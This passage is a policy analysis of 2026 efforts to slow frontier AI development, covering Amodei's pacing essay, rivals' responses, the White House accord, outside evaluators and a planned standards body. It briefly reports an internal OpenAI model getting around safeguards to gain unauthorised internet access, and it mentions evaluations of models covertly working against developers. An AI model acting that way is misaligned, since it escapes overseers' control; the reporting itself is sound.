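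The evidence is Amodei's own account, and he has a stake in the claim. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that job candidates may cite a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters. He also objects that a company racing to lead induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

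### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026 AI company employees called for slower development in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Amodei (2026) used the same phrase and linked to the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could cause a catastrophe.

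He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. The other two steps need other people's agreement.

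Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with such access. This is the closest case here to a rival improving its safety practices in response to a published commitment. But Altman also said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, so the essay may have affected the timing and content of his promise more than his views.

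Others agreed to less. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back releases. Hassabis supported the essay's direction and pointed to his own July proposal for a standards body.

#### The dissenters

Mark Zuckerberg set out Meta's opposite position in an essay on 10 August, before Amodei published his. He warned that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five companies and found that their most consequential disagreement was over slowing or stopping development. Meta rejected review before release and proposed instead to give the government partly trained models and technical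 staff during training.

The White House had considered a joint public and private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting based on unnamed sources.

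Critics doubted Amodei's motives too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. If everyone slows equally, the leader keeps its lead, so a competitor could read the proposal as an attempt to preserve Anthropic's position, even if Amodei was sincere.

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* read Amodei's call for cooperation as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei had given the newspaper grounds for this reading by also supporting restrictions on chip exports to China. A goal that reassures American rivals can increase hostility elsewhere, and President Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins" is unlikely to have reduced it.

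#### The accord and the standards body

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Report's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026), the companies agreed to create independent oversight committees within or alongside their boards, bring in outside auditors, monitor their models during training and use, and set up units to check that the monitoring works. They would also consult regularly on common standards. None of these measures limits the pace of development, which may be why Meta and Nvidia could sign.

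Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile planning their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the collaboration on 15 September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

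A proposed AI safety body would mainly set practical benchmarks for the safety commitments Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already made in public, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). It would also support testing before release, standardise incident reports and accredit auditors. Companies would then have less room to interpret their own promises, as OpenAI did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

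The body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, can fine or expel its members, and is supervised by a federal agency. Without government oversight, the new body might not be able to fine or expel anyone. It also wouldn't cover Meta or most developers of open models at first, so the competitors least willing to slow down would remain outside.

### What the companies had carried out by December

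| Commitment | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | METR staff at work since October, with some material off limits |
| OpenAI's matching pledge | Agreements with four outside groups, with narrower access |
| White House accord | Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI; little public evidence about the other signatories |
| Joint standards body | Planned, with no sign of a launch |
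| Shared limits on pace | No agreement |

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work. Six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

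Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI, in negotiating the terms, sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because the findings might reveal trade secrets. Anthropic became more open in later negotiations, according to one of Reuters' sources.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but concluded that the access fell short of what Altman had promised. Apollo, for example, has six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developer. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose any refusal to confirm.

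OpenAI described these agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. The accord calls for outside auditors and experts, which is easier to satisfy than a promise of employee-level access. A broad agreement with modest terms may therefore have given OpenAI a lower standard to cite. But four specialist groups now have access to some of its internal material, and they might not have had it without the September pledge.

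#### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

Anthropic's prospectus is more guarded than Amodei's essays. Mowshowitz reads it as committing the company to embedded evaluators but making the rest of the plan depend on the whole industry. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, quotes the prospectus as warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

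Such a condition works only if somebody defines it and checks whether others have met it. If "the whole industry" includes Meta, Zuckerberg's position is enough to keep the pledge from taking effect. Tech Trenches raised a similar objection in June to an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same.

### Who slowed down, and why

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, a decision it made months before OpenAI and others responded to Amodei's essay. Amodei later estimated that the delay probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches.

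OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after Amodei's essay. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the pause also followed an incident in which an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. That incident would have given OpenAI a strong reason to pause regardless of what Anthropic had said.

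Anthropic's delay in training its next model looks more voluntary. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that no security incident, or credible concern about one, lay behind it. He said the delay was meant to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", so Anthropic had decided on it within about six weeks of OpenAI's pause. Waiting may have put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage while its main rival was also held up, but Amodei didn't give this as a reason.

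Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, because the delay appears in the prospectus. But the delay was only partial. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and Anthropic released two new models on 9 November.

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, according to the Japanese report *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026). The wait Anthropic is testing alone is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he wants for everyone. The gap roughly measures how much competition still keeps the company from slowing down as much as it says it wants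 to.

Investors showed no clear sign of objecting to the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10 per cent during trading on the day of the essay, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But the shares were recovering from a fall the previous week, and some funds had to buy them because an index provider was adding the company that day.

None of these cases shows a developer slowing down because a rival had said it would slow down. OpenAI came close to saying that rivals' statements weren't enough. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that on 30 November, eleven weeks after Altman's pledge, the company wrote that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. OpenAI also said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

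OpenAI responded by publishing how its models' perplexity had changed over time, although it considers the figures commercially sensitive. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a falling figure indicates a more capable model. If several developers published it, each could see whether the others' progress had slowed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of monitoring sustains restraint. The figures would be comparable only if every model predicted the same text and none had seen it in training. An outside party would have to choose that text, keep it secret and run the test.
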